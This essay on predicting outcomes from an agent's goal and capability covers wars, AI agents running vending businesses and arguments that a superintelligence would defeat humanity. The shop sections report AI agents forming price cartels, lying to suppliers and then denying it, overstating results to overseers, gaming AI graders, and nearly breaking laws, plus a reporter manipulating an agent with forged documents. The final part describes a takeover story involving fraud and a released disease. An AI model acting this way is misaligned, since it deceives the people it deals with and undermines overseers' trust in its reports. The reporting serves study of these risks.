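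Real governments will do worse than this if they choose their wars by their own estimates. Suppose a government attacks whenever it expects the cost to be below 100. It will start some wars because it guessed too low and stay out of others because it guessed too high, so the wars it fights will include more underestimates than overestimates. This effect grows stronger as the cost becomes harder to estimate, so wars should exceed their expected cost more often when the aim depends on compliance. Sullivan draws the same conclusion about strong states underestimating the cost of victory.

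Her data cover military operations by the most powerful states since the Second World War. According to the University of Georgia's *Power play*, these states failed to achieve their objectives in 39 per cent of them, despite overwhelming military superiority. Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan* summarises a follow-up study from 2008, which separates the operations by aim:

| What the main aim required | Average length | Success rate |
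|---|---|---|
| Force alone | 15 months | 75% |
| Compliance by the target | 36 months | Under 50% |

All the intervening states were major powers, so lack of strength is unlikely to explain the gap. A great power may be a hundred times better than its opponent at destroying vehicles yet have no advantage in determining what the opponent will tolerate.

The comparison is observational, though. States choose their aims, and they may try to take an objective by force mainly when they can see that it will be easy. Operations that depend on compliance may also differ in other ways, such as involving guerrillas more often. Knowing the aim improves the forecast, but the strong side still failed a quarter of the time when its aim could be achieved by force alone.

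Sullivan also built a model to estimate the chance of success beforehand. Its inputs include the main objective, the nature of the target, whether another strong state will step in on the target's side, and whether the intervening state will have an ally. A government could know most of these before it commits itself, which is an advantage over a theory that needs to know which strategies both sides will use.

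### Vietnam through Sullivan's scheme

The United States sent combat troops to Vietnam in March 1965. Arreguín-Toft reports that the United States had about 194 million people to North Vietnam's 19 million, and about 2.5 million in its armed forces to North Vietnam's 256,000. The United States was about fifty times as powerful on his measure, even after he halves the American figure. A forecaster who looked only at these numbers would have expected a quick American victory.

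The first step in Sullivan's scheme is to identify what would have counted as victory. In February 1966 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that the United States wanted to end the insurrection that North Vietnam was directing against South Vietnam, not to destroy or overthrow the North's government. Because that government would remain in place, success required its leaders to stop directing the insurrection, so the aim falls on the compliance side of her table.

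The other inputs were mostly unfavourable too. The United States was fighting guerrillas as well as a regular army. The Soviet Union and China supplied North Vietnam, and the possibility that China would send combat troops was one reason for Washington not to invade the North. The United States had an ally in South Vietnam, but had to defend it. We have not run Sullivan's model for this war, but her averages for this kind of aim suggest about three years of fighting and a less than even chance of success. American combat lasted nearly eight years, until January 1973, and North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975.

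The Vietnam War included both kinds of contest. The Americans were overwhelmingly successful in pitched battles against regular units. North Vietnam's leaders studied these defeats, concluded that their large units would nearly always lose, and put more resources into the guerrilla war. They could choose which kind of contest to enter, as a chess player who is ahead in material can choose to exchange pieces.

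The US bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 was meant to find the point at which the North's leaders would give up. Nobody knew where that point was, or whether the United States could reach it with the force it was willing to use. According to Arreguín-Toft, McNamara had concluded by 1967, after two years of bombing, that reaching it would have amounted to virtual genocide, which was more than the United States was willing to do.

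Vietnam is an easy case for the scheme, because its outcome is well known and Sullivan's averages describe wars like it. The 1991 Gulf War is a useful check from the other side of her table. The American-led coalition wanted Iraq's army out of Kuwait, which force could achieve regardless of what Iraq's leaders decided. It succeeded in about six weeks. Over the following decade, the same coalition had far less success in getting Iraq to cooperate with weapons inspectors.

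### Afghanistan and the choice of success criterion

American aims in Afghanistan changed several times during the war, which lasted from October 2001 to August 2021, whereas the main aim in Vietnam had stayed much the same. The first aims were to destroy al-Qaeda, which had carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, and to remove the Taliban government that sheltered it. Within a few years the United States was also building ministries, training an Afghan army and fighting a Taliban insurgency. In March 2009 President Obama narrowed the stated goal to disrupting, dismantling and defeating al-Qaeda, but he also sent more troops to fight the Taliban.

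| Success criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Remove the Taliban government | Achieved by December 2001 |
| Kill or capture Osama bin Laden | Achieved in May 2011, in Pakistan |
| Prevent another attack on the scale of 2001 | None by the withdrawal, but the war's contribution is uncertain |
| Leave an Afghan government that can defend itself | Failed in August 2021 |

Judged early, the US war in Afghanistan was a victory. The publisher's summary of *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2005) credits the book's theory with explaining how the United States won "in a few months" while the Soviet Union lost its Afghan war after a decade. Sixteen years after the book came out, the Taliban were back in Kabul. That verdict was defensible if the war was about removing a government, but it looks badly mistaken if the war was about who would govern Afghanistan afterwards.

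Sullivan's distinction fits this history well. Force alone was enough to remove the Taliban, but keeping them out required millions of Afghans to support a new government, and its soldiers to keep fighting for it after the Americans left. The war therefore included one aim that strong states usually achieve and another that they often don't. The early success may even have encouraged the Americans to pursue the larger aim, because winning quickly gave them little reason to doubt themselves.

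Judging every war by its original aims prevents a government from claiming victory by lowering its ambitions. Sullivan and Michael Koch did this for 126 interventions by great powers since the Second World War. World Politics Review's *Under the Influence* concludes from their study that war is an effective way to project power but a poor way to achieve political ends. Under this method, however, a war can count as a success because the state achieved its first objective in two months, even if it then spent nineteen years failing to achieve another.

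A forecaster can avoid the problem of unclear victory with a prediction that names an event and a date, such as "The Taliban will have lost Kabul by the end of 2001", rather than "America will win in Afghanistan".

### Did the strong side only lack the will?

Many people say that the United States could have won in Vietnam if it had really wanted to. If they are right, it lost because it didn't pursue the goal hard enough, so the defeat is not evidence against predicting results from an agent's goal and capability.

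The political scientist Andrew Mack developed this reply into a theory in 1975. A weak state under attack is usually fighting for its survival, and the strong state isn't. The strong state's public, or rival members of its elite, will therefore tire of the war sooner and force a withdrawal. Mack thought one could predict this from the balance of power, because the greater the imbalance, the less the strong side has at stake. On this view, a state with a larger advantage in capability pursues its goal less steadily, so even a very large advantage may not decide the outcome.

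Mack's theory predicts which side will lack resolve, so it can be tested, and some evidence counts against it. Arreguín-Toft points out that strong states often act as if their survival were at stake. Britain fought two small republics in the South African War of 1899–1902 partly because it believed that its hold on India, and with it the empire, depended on the sea route around the Cape. Resolve can also grow once a war has begun, as it did for the Americans in Vietnam and the Soviets in Afghanistan. Finally, strong states lost at an increasing rate over two centuries. If the imbalance of power determined the imbalance of resolve, that rate should have stayed steady unless something else changed.

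The everyday version of the reply is much weaker, because it doesn't specify a level of will in advance. The United States fought in Vietnam for nearly eight years and lost more than 58,000 Americans, which seems enough to count as trying. Someone who infers a lack of will from the defeat alone could explain any defeat that way, just as one could explain why Dennett's lectern stays put by saying that it wants to.

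A forecaster can repair the claim by treating the losses a state will accept as part of its effective goal. A state usually wants victory only within certain limits on lives, money and time, and a forecaster can estimate those limits before the war from the stakes, past wars and what the public will accept. The Vietnam War would have refuted a forecast that the United States would achieve its aim within three years and with fewer than 20,000 deaths.

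Guerrillas fight to wear down the strong side's will by making the war longer and more expensive than its public expected, so a forecaster can't treat that will as fixed. They lose most of the battles and may never threaten to defeat the strong side's army. An estimate of the capability margin has to include their skill at wearing down will, which neither a CINC score nor a count of soldiers measures.

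## AI agents running a shop: what success means in an open-ended task

Someone who asks an AI agent to run a shop may never say what would count as success. The task has no end date, the agent can try almost anything, and the owner, customers and suppliers want different things from the shop. A forecaster may be right that the agent is trying to run the shop well and still not know which outcomes would prove the forecast wrong.

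Two trials of the same job show how much the success criterion matters. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business that scores the agent only on the money it has at the end. In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic let a Claude model run a real shop for Anthropic's staff.

### A simulated year with a single score

*Vending-Bench* (2025) introduced the simulation to test whether a model can do a simple job sensibly over a long period. Each step was easy, but the models often got worse as a run went on. The Decoder's *As a virtual vending machine manager, AI swings from business smarts* reports that they sometimes outperformed people and sometimes lapsed into conspiracy theories.

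In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email and moves goods from storage to the vending machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

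The model is told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" after a year, so unsold stock counts for nothing. A forecaster still has to choose what balance counts as success. A model that finishes with $15,000 has thirty times the money it started with, but far less than the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs once estimated a good strategy could earn. That run would be a success if the threshold were making a profit, but not if it were coming close to the best possible result.

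### What the averages predict

The table gives average final balances from five or six runs per model. The figures for the newest models come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in late September.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
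| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |

Newer models have generally earned more. Grok 4.3 averaged $35, Grok 4.5 $3,887 and Grok 4.6 $9,047. Andon Labs also fits a straight line to the record-setting models. The line rises by $822 a month and fits them closely, but it leaves out every model that earned less than an older one, so the close fit is little help in predicting how the next model will do. Opus 5.5 earned less than its predecessor Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 earned about half as much as Opus 5. If newer models are more capable in general, then general ability distinguishes models that run the shop well from those that run it badly, but it predicts the order among the best models poorly.

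Results also vary a good deal between runs of the same model. Andon Labs gives margins of ±$1,074 for Astra and ±$2,094 for Opus 5. If these are standard deviations of single runs, and the results roughly follow a bell curve, one run by Astra would beat one run by Opus 5 about 97 per cent of the time. If they are standard errors of a five-run average, single runs vary more than twice as much, and the figure falls to 79 per cent. Astra is a clear favourite either way, but Opus 5 and Opus 4.7, whose averages differ by only $245, are almost equally likely to win a single-run comparison.

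According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and to find good prices by bargaining or changing suppliers. They therefore pursue the goal steadily and are skilled at the job.

An agent can have a clearly scored goal and still be unlikely to do well. CEO-Bench, a test from Princeton University, gives a model a million simulated dollars and 500 simulated days to run a software company, and scores it by the cash left at the end. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most models went broke and that a simple fixed rule that used no AI beat nearly all of them. A forecaster would have known the goal and how success was measured, but could still have badly overestimated how capable the models were relative to the task.

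### Competition, and what the balance leaves out

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and cut prices, but each is scored separately. GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, so the solo averages were a good guide to the winner, though a worse one to the amounts earned. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 in the Arena, 27 per cent less than it had earned alone. Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930, a very small gap that reversed their solo order.

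Some models tried to avoid this loss by fixing prices. In an earlier Arena test, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

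Opus 5.5 was less scrupulous with suppliers. In one solo run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the model had the true one in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose, so this wasn't a memory error. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't been charged for.

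None of this lowers the score unless it costs money, so someone who predicts a high balance hasn't predicted whether the agent will be honest. An agent doesn't need to lie to earn a high balance either, since Astra earned the most and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending test, makes the related point that researchers can learn little from final results alone about why an agent succeeded or failed.

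### The first real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

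The published instructions told Claudius that it owned the machine, that its task was to make profits by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They set no end date or profit target.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers, including two for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it refused requests for harmful goods. But it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online for all six, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free.

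Claudius made its biggest single loss on metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others wanted one too. Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its 25 per cent staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

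At the end of March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It recovered later that day, and Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave in so easily because it was trained to be helpful. If so, its effective goal was partly to please whoever was talking to it, and a forecast based only on the stated goal of profit was bound to be too confident. Poor tools are another possible explanation, and the next phase changed both the model and the tools.

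### More tools and a manager

Anthropic's follow-up *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers the second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later 4.5, replaced the old model. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, browse supplier websites and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Customers paid more and waited longer, but Claudius quoted prices and delivery times it could meet.

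These changes largely eliminated loss-making weeks, and the business set up machines in New York and London. Another agent, Clothius, took over branded clothing and other custom goods, many of which made a decent profit.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free gifts by half. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which give up an item's whole price rather than part of it. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. Growing sales may explain part of the rise in refunds and credits. But much of the eagerness to please had probably moved from discounts to refunds, so someone who tracked only discounts would have missed it. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of Seymour. Both agents ran on the same model,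 so they tended to share blind spots.

People still had to step in. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until someone told them about a 1958 American law that bans onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. After a vote that was supposed to choose a name for Seymour, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive.

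### Later trials with real money

Agents were running seven real vending machines in several companies' offices by August 2025, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Wall Street Journal reporters then tested Claudius in their newsroom, where they had no reason to protect its profits. Futurism reports that Claudius started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. One reporter showed it forged documents stating that the company's mission included fun for the newspaper's staff and that the board had suspended all for-profit sales.

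In 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent, Luna, $100,000, a credit card and two human employees to manage. The $100,000 would cover only about thirteen months' rent, so the shop has to earn money to last the lease without more funding. But the founders say they opened it to find out what an AI manager can't yet do, so a shop that failed could still be a success for them if they learned from it.

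Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* let models invent their own businesses. According to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a page of AI-written summaries, each business started with $1,000, and all fifteen had lost money after 77 hours.

| Model | Businesses | Sales | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 11 | $203 |
| A Google model | 5 | 1 | $256 |

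Astra ranks first because it spent the least, and an agent that had done nothing would have beaten all fifteen. General ability didn't predict this order well. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 had recently taken first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used measure of general ability. The averages also hide variation between businesses, since Astra's worst lost $254, more than each of four of Fable's five. After so few hours, the losses mostly show how much each model spent before it had customers.

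### Whether Claudius succeeded

The verdict on Project Vend depends on what the owner wanted.

| Success criterion | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Failed | Mostly achieved |
| Customer satisfaction | Mixed: bargains and unusual goods, but false payment details | Probably better: realistic promises and many refunds, but higher prices |
| Staying within the rules | Mixed: refused harmful orders, but invented facts | Failed without help: people stopped an illegal contract and an illegal wage |
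| Lasting another year | Unlikely without new money | Plausible, if people keep rescuing it |

After the first phase, Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius. That is a fair judgment of a shopkeeper who loses money, though an employee who bought a tungsten cube for less than it cost the shop might well have disagreed. The second phase looks clearly better on profit, but an owner who cared most about obeying the law would still not leave the shop unattended.

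A forecaster who knew every fact in the table beforehand still couldn't have said whether "Claudius will run the shop well" was true. More evidence about the agent wouldn't help, because nobody had chosen which criteria to use for judging how well the shop was run.

### Four ways a goal can fail to fix an outcome class

An open-ended task has no end date, so the prediction that the better manager will make more money can't be checked until someone decides when to count. Suppose one manager makes $100 a week from the start, while another spends $1,000 on an engraving machine and then makes $150 a week. The first manager is $500 ahead after ten weeks, they are level after twenty, and the second is $1,600 ahead after a year. During the second phase, Andon Labs bought a laser engraver that made it easier to profit from tungsten cubes, but the purchase would have counted as a loss in a test that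 ended the next day. Vending-Bench avoids this problem by setting a deadline, as chess does with a clock.

An owner who says only "make money and keep people happy" hasn't said how much profit they would give up to avoid a complaint. Suppose a shop can make $200 in a week with six complaints or $120 with one. The first week is better if the owner would give up less than $16 to avoid each complaint, and the second is better if the owner would give up more. A forecaster doesn't need this exchange rate when one week has both more profit and fewer complaints, since any such owner would call that week the more successful one. But a capable agent soon runs out of ways to improve one without worsening the other, and then which week counts as better depends on the exchange rate.

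Even an owner who cares only about profit has to say what counts as profit. Suppose a shop takes $500 in a week, its goods cost $350, and people spend five hours fixing its mistakes. The shop made $150 if their time is free and lost $50 if it costs $40 an hour. The instruction "run it well" leaves far more open, such as whether a good shopkeeper refuses a doubtful refund, or whether an office snack shop should sell metal cubes at all. The agent will settle such questions somehow, and may settle them differently from the forecaster. The reporter with the forged documents exploited this by giving Claudius a new account of what the business was for.

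**An agent's actions can change what people want.** Probably few people at Anthropic wanted a tungsten cube before a colleague asked for one and Claudius took up the idea. If Claudius had refused, the same people might have been content with crisps. The shop could have satisfied its customers in either case, with completely different goods, so predicting that it will satisfy them doesn't tell us which goods it will sell. It's also unclear whether to judge the cubes by what people wanted before or after Claudius sold them. Claudius's discounts probably changed what customers wanted too, by teaching them to ask for more.

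Changing preferences cause this problem only if the criterion for success refers to them. In CEO-Bench, customers' preferences shift and competitors raise customers' expectations, which makes the job harder, but cash at the end still determines the result.

### Narrower forecasts

A forecaster could instead predict something more specific than that the shop will do well, such as that it will have goods to sell. Almost any way of running a shop requires stock, so the forecaster doesn't need to know which way the owner or the agent prefers. Bostrom reasons the same way about means that serve many goals. The prediction would have been correct in the first phase, when Claudius watched its stock and reordered when it ran low.

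The forecast that a good manager will keep the shop stocked is safe because it would usually hold for a bad manager too. If a good manager has stock on 95 per cent of days and a bad one on 90 per cent, a full fridge is almost no evidence of which manager we have. Claudius's fridge was full while it lost money. The forecast also depends on the deadline, since a skilled agent should let its stock run out in the last days of a Vending-Bench run, when unsold goods don't count.

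A forecaster can be more specific by making several narrow forecasts, for example that the shop will make a profit in at least ten of the next twelve weeks, that nobody will have to cancel an illegal contract, and that valid refunds will arrive within a week. Each one can turn out true or false without anyone deciding how much it matters relative to the others. But if two come true and one doesn't, the forecaster still can't say whether the shop succeeded.

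### Proxies

Another approach is to use a measurable stand-in for success, as Vending-Bench does with the bank balance. This makes the forecast easy to check, but the forecast is then about the balance rather than whether an owner would approve. Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent sure that a model will finish the year with over $5,000. If an owner who knew everything the model had done would approve of 60 per cent of the years that ended above $5,000 and 20 per cent of the rest, the chance of approval is only 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 56 per cent.

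The gap between the proxy and what the owner wants may widen if the agent is told the proxy, as with reward hacking. Models in Vending-Bench are told that only the balance counts, and some of them lie and refuse refunds. A forecaster could avoid encouraging this by telling the agent to run a decent business and recording the balance without telling it. But the balance would then no longer be the agent's stated goal, so the forecaster would have less reason to expect a high balance.

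A proxy can also come from an easier setting, such as a score in a simulated shop that stands in for performance in a real one. Anthropic warns that simulations are limited because real customers produce situations that nobody thought to include. For example, the simulated customers in Vending-Bench may demand refunds, but the onion contract came from a real customer.

### Judging afterwards

The forecaster can also let the *principal*, the person or organisation the agent works for, decide what counts as success, and predict that the principal will be satisfied. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports such a test at the research organisation Epoch AI. Six models did real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general ability, so anyone who used that index to predict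 a satisfied employer would have been wrong.

This method can take account of things nobody wrote down, such as whether the agent should have taken a joke order for onions seriously. But the forecaster has to predict the judge's verdict as well as the agent's actions. Suppose a forecaster correctly expects a small loss and many happy customers. An owner who needs money for rent would call that a failure, while the founders of Andon Labs might call it a useful experiment. The principal's standards may also change during the year, perhaps because of what the agent has done.

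An agent may learn to please its judge without doing the job. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly but bad at working out what the user wanted. A human judge who relies on the agent's own reports can be misled too. After one night of messages between Claudius and Seymour Cash, Seymour described $527 of business as an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". The owner can check the money against the accounts, but would have to ask customers whether they were satisfied.

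## The forecast that humanity would lose to a superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if any group uses anything like today's methods to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humanity, everyone on Earth will die. Nobody could dismiss such a system and try again, as the owner of a failing shop can with a manager. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt such work, and Soares is its president.

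### An easy call with an unknown path

Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into hard calls and easy calls. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler lists the hard calls they leave open: when someone will build a superintelligence, whether it will grow out of language models, and how it would kill people. These are hard because small changes in the world could change the answers. An easy call predicts where a system will end up whatever path it takes. For example, an ice cube in a glass of water will melt, although nobody can calculate the paths of its molecules.

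On the book's website, under the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they make the same point about Stockfish 17 that Arbital makes about Deep Blue, and extend it to AIs that act in the real world. As these AIs get smarter, it becomes easier to predict that they will get what they are aiming for, but harder to predict their actions.

The ice cube comparison shows that an end state can be easier to predict than the path to it, but not that a conflict with a superintelligence has such an end state. An ice cube melts because heat flows into it from the water, and nobody steers it. To support the claim about superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares need the Stockfish comparison, which depends on the five conditions. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, also objects that the physics examples hint at the certainty of a natural law,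 which he guesses is more certainty than even Yudkowsky and Soares have. His complaint is fair, because people have watched ice melt countless times but have never seen a conflict with a superintelligence.

The book does include a story of how humanity might lose. According to the review *If anyone builds it everyone dies another semi outsider*, an AI gets money by fraud and theft, builds laboratories, and releases a slow disease that only it can partly cure. Desperate institutions give it more computing power to find treatments, and it uses that power to build robots that replace human workers. The story can't support the forecast much, but an implausible step in it doesn't refute the forecast either, just as an amateur who guesses Stockfish's plan wrongly can still expect to lose.

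### What each step needs

The argument has five main steps, and each relies mostly on one of the conditions.

| Step | Condition it relies on |
|---|---|
| The AI keeps working towards some goal over long periods | Steady pursuit |
| The goal isn't what its designers wanted and gives people little or no weight | Known effective goal |
| The AI could get what it needs from where it starts | Reachable goal |
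| People could not stop it | Sufficient capability margin |
| Everyone would die as a result | Definite success criterion |

"Everyone is dead" is a much more definite test than "the shop is doing well", but the argument doesn't assume that the AI's goal is to kill everyone. Knowing an agent's goal and capability lets you predict only that it will reach the goal, so the argument must also show that people would die if the AI succeeded. Let *D* be the set of end states in which everyone is dead. Even if the AI were certain to bring about some state in its outcome class *O*(*G*), the forecast would hold only if nearly all the states it might choose were also in *D*.

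Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* reports that Yudkowsky explained the link to the interviewer Ezra Klein by saying that people who build a skyscraper on an ant heap aren't trying to kill the ants. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reasons similarly. Introducing an interview with him, Rodriguez writes that Kokotajlo expects extinction by default because a superintelligence could pursue its goals better without people. He still gives humanity a 25 to 30 per cent chance of a much better future, in which countries agree on how to develop AI and check each other's hardware.

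### Who is playing, and for what

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett commented on MIRI's newly published communications strategy, and another reader asked why he didn't accept the Stockfish example. Barnett replied that the example leaves too much unstated. He asked why people and AIs would be playing a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and why all the people would be on one side and all the AIs on the other. He also asked whether the AI would want to win, and whether winning means having more resources than people or killing everyone.

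The number of sides would depend on how many powerful AIs there are. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) distinguishes between worlds with one dominant AI, a few AIs in rough balance, and a vast number of AIs. A single dominant AI could redistribute everything as it liked, so the outcome would depend only on the goals its makers gave it. In the other two worlds, a forecaster would also need to know how the AIs would deal with each other.

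Yudkowsky expects the AIs to make deals with each other. In the ideal version of such a deal, according to Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), they would read each other's code, agree how much control over the future each would get, and adopt one shared set of goals. Bayesian Investor doubts that it would work quite like this, because an AI may have no explicit list of goals to merge and might deceive the others about its code. Looser cooperation could still be enough to shut people out, just as European states that had fought each other for centuries divided most of Africa among themselves. But an AI that expected a poor share from such a deal might do better by siding with people, so anyone using the chess comparison can't simply assume that the AIs would form one team.

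In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects that no single AI will be able to overthrow the world's governments. He thinks that instead of fighting humans, AIs with their own goals would campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade. People might well be better off, because both sides gain from specialising.

Specialisation makes trading better than leaving each other alone, but it doesn't make trading better than taking. An AI that cared only about its own goal would use force if

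value of what it could seize − cost of the conflict > value of continued trade

Suppose the land and energy a city uses are worth 100 to the AI, and trade with the city is worth 30. If the AI would lose 90 in a conflict, seizing the city gains it only 10, so it trades. If the AI becomes so capable that it would lose only 20, seizing the city gains it 80, and it has no selfish reason to go on trading. The capability margin therefore affects whether there is a fight as well as who would win it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* favours legal rights for AIs as a way to keep the peace, but one of its co-authors concedes that conditions might change so much that no trade would benefit both sides.

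Barnett is right that the Stockfish comparison assumes a fight, because the rules of chess force one. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show separately that a superintelligence would have more to gain from taking than from trading. That becomes more plausible as the AI's capability advantage over humans grows, but it also depends on what the AI wants and which other AIs exist.

### How bad a loss

Losing could mean that people no longer control their future, that a billion people die, or that everyone dies. Commenters argued about this under the same strategy document. In the copy of the thread on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, one commenter put the chance that literally everyone dies below 50 per cent even if AIs take over, though he thought a billion deaths quite possible. An AI might care about people slightly, and keeping some of them alive would take only a tiny part of its resources.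 It might also spare them as part of a deal with some other party.

A MIRI staff member found it implausible that future systems would keep people physically alive. Others thought the distinction pointless, since hardly anyone would be reassured that the AI might keep a few people, or scans of their brains. That is a reasonable view of how much the difference matters, but it doesn't make it any more probable that everyone would die. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of a takeover, and thinks a takeover would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, should put only 45 per cent on everyone dying that way.

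The book's title also leaves out the word "probably". *The IABIED statement is not literally true* argues that people could build a superintelligence in some way that everyone survives. A reader replied that if a major nuclear power launched most of its missiles, more than a billion people would die, and it would be pedantic to object that the country might aim them all at the ocean. The reply works, but it turns the title into a claim about probability, and many reviewers disagree with the book about that probability. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, for instance, takes the danger seriously but rejects near-certainty.

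### The AI chief executive

In 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman questioned the size of a superintelligence's advantage over humanity in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They accepted that AIs will outperform people in many fields, including hacking and parts of science, but argued that the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and people helped by AIs with short-term goals.

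Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if it leads to a product that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A company's ten-year strategy has a long-term goal, because nobody can be confident that it works until the company has carried it out. They argue that people would lose control only if powerful AIs with long-term goals existed and were far more useful in several key fields than AIs with only short-term goals.

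Barak and Edelman imagine two companies. In one, a human chief executive consults an AI adviser, which might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The executive can understand this reason and track the market share. In the other, an AI runs the company by a strategy that nobody can summarise and that works only if the company follows it to the end. The strategy resembles a queen sacrifice in chess that a player can justify only by working through an enormous number of possible replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that such a strategy would work in the real world, which is far less predictable than chess, or that a board of directors would trust it.

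Their main reason is that being clever helps less as plans get longer. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple rule at forecasting tomorrow's weather, but a few months ahead it does little better than the seasonal average. They think business and politics behave similarly. As evidence, they cite the Swedish army's entrance tests, where male doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above, although they earned three times as much.

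The same data are also consistent with a larger role for intelligence. Among company heads, the average score rose with company size, from about 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, also points out that companies may accept lower scores in exchange for other useful qualities, such as charisma. And we can infer little about a system far outside the human range from scores that vary by one or two standard deviations among people.

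### What chaos rules out

Jeffrey Heninger makes the argument about unpredictability more precise in AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. In a *chaotic* system, small differences in the starting state grow rapidly into large ones. In a related post on pinball, AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round bumpers. The number of bounces that anyone can predict is therefore about

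ln(size of a bumper / initial uncertainty) / ln 5

Someone who knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom can predict about 12 bounces. Measuring a thousand times more precisely, if that were possible, would add only about four more. A superintelligence could therefore be vastly better than a person at measuring and calculating and still predict only slightly further ahead.

Chaos does limit what an agent can predict, but it puts a much weaker limit on what the agent can achieve. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if chaos made clever planning useless, people could not outwit other animals either. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI made the same point by noting that humans and squirrels are both subject to chaos theory.

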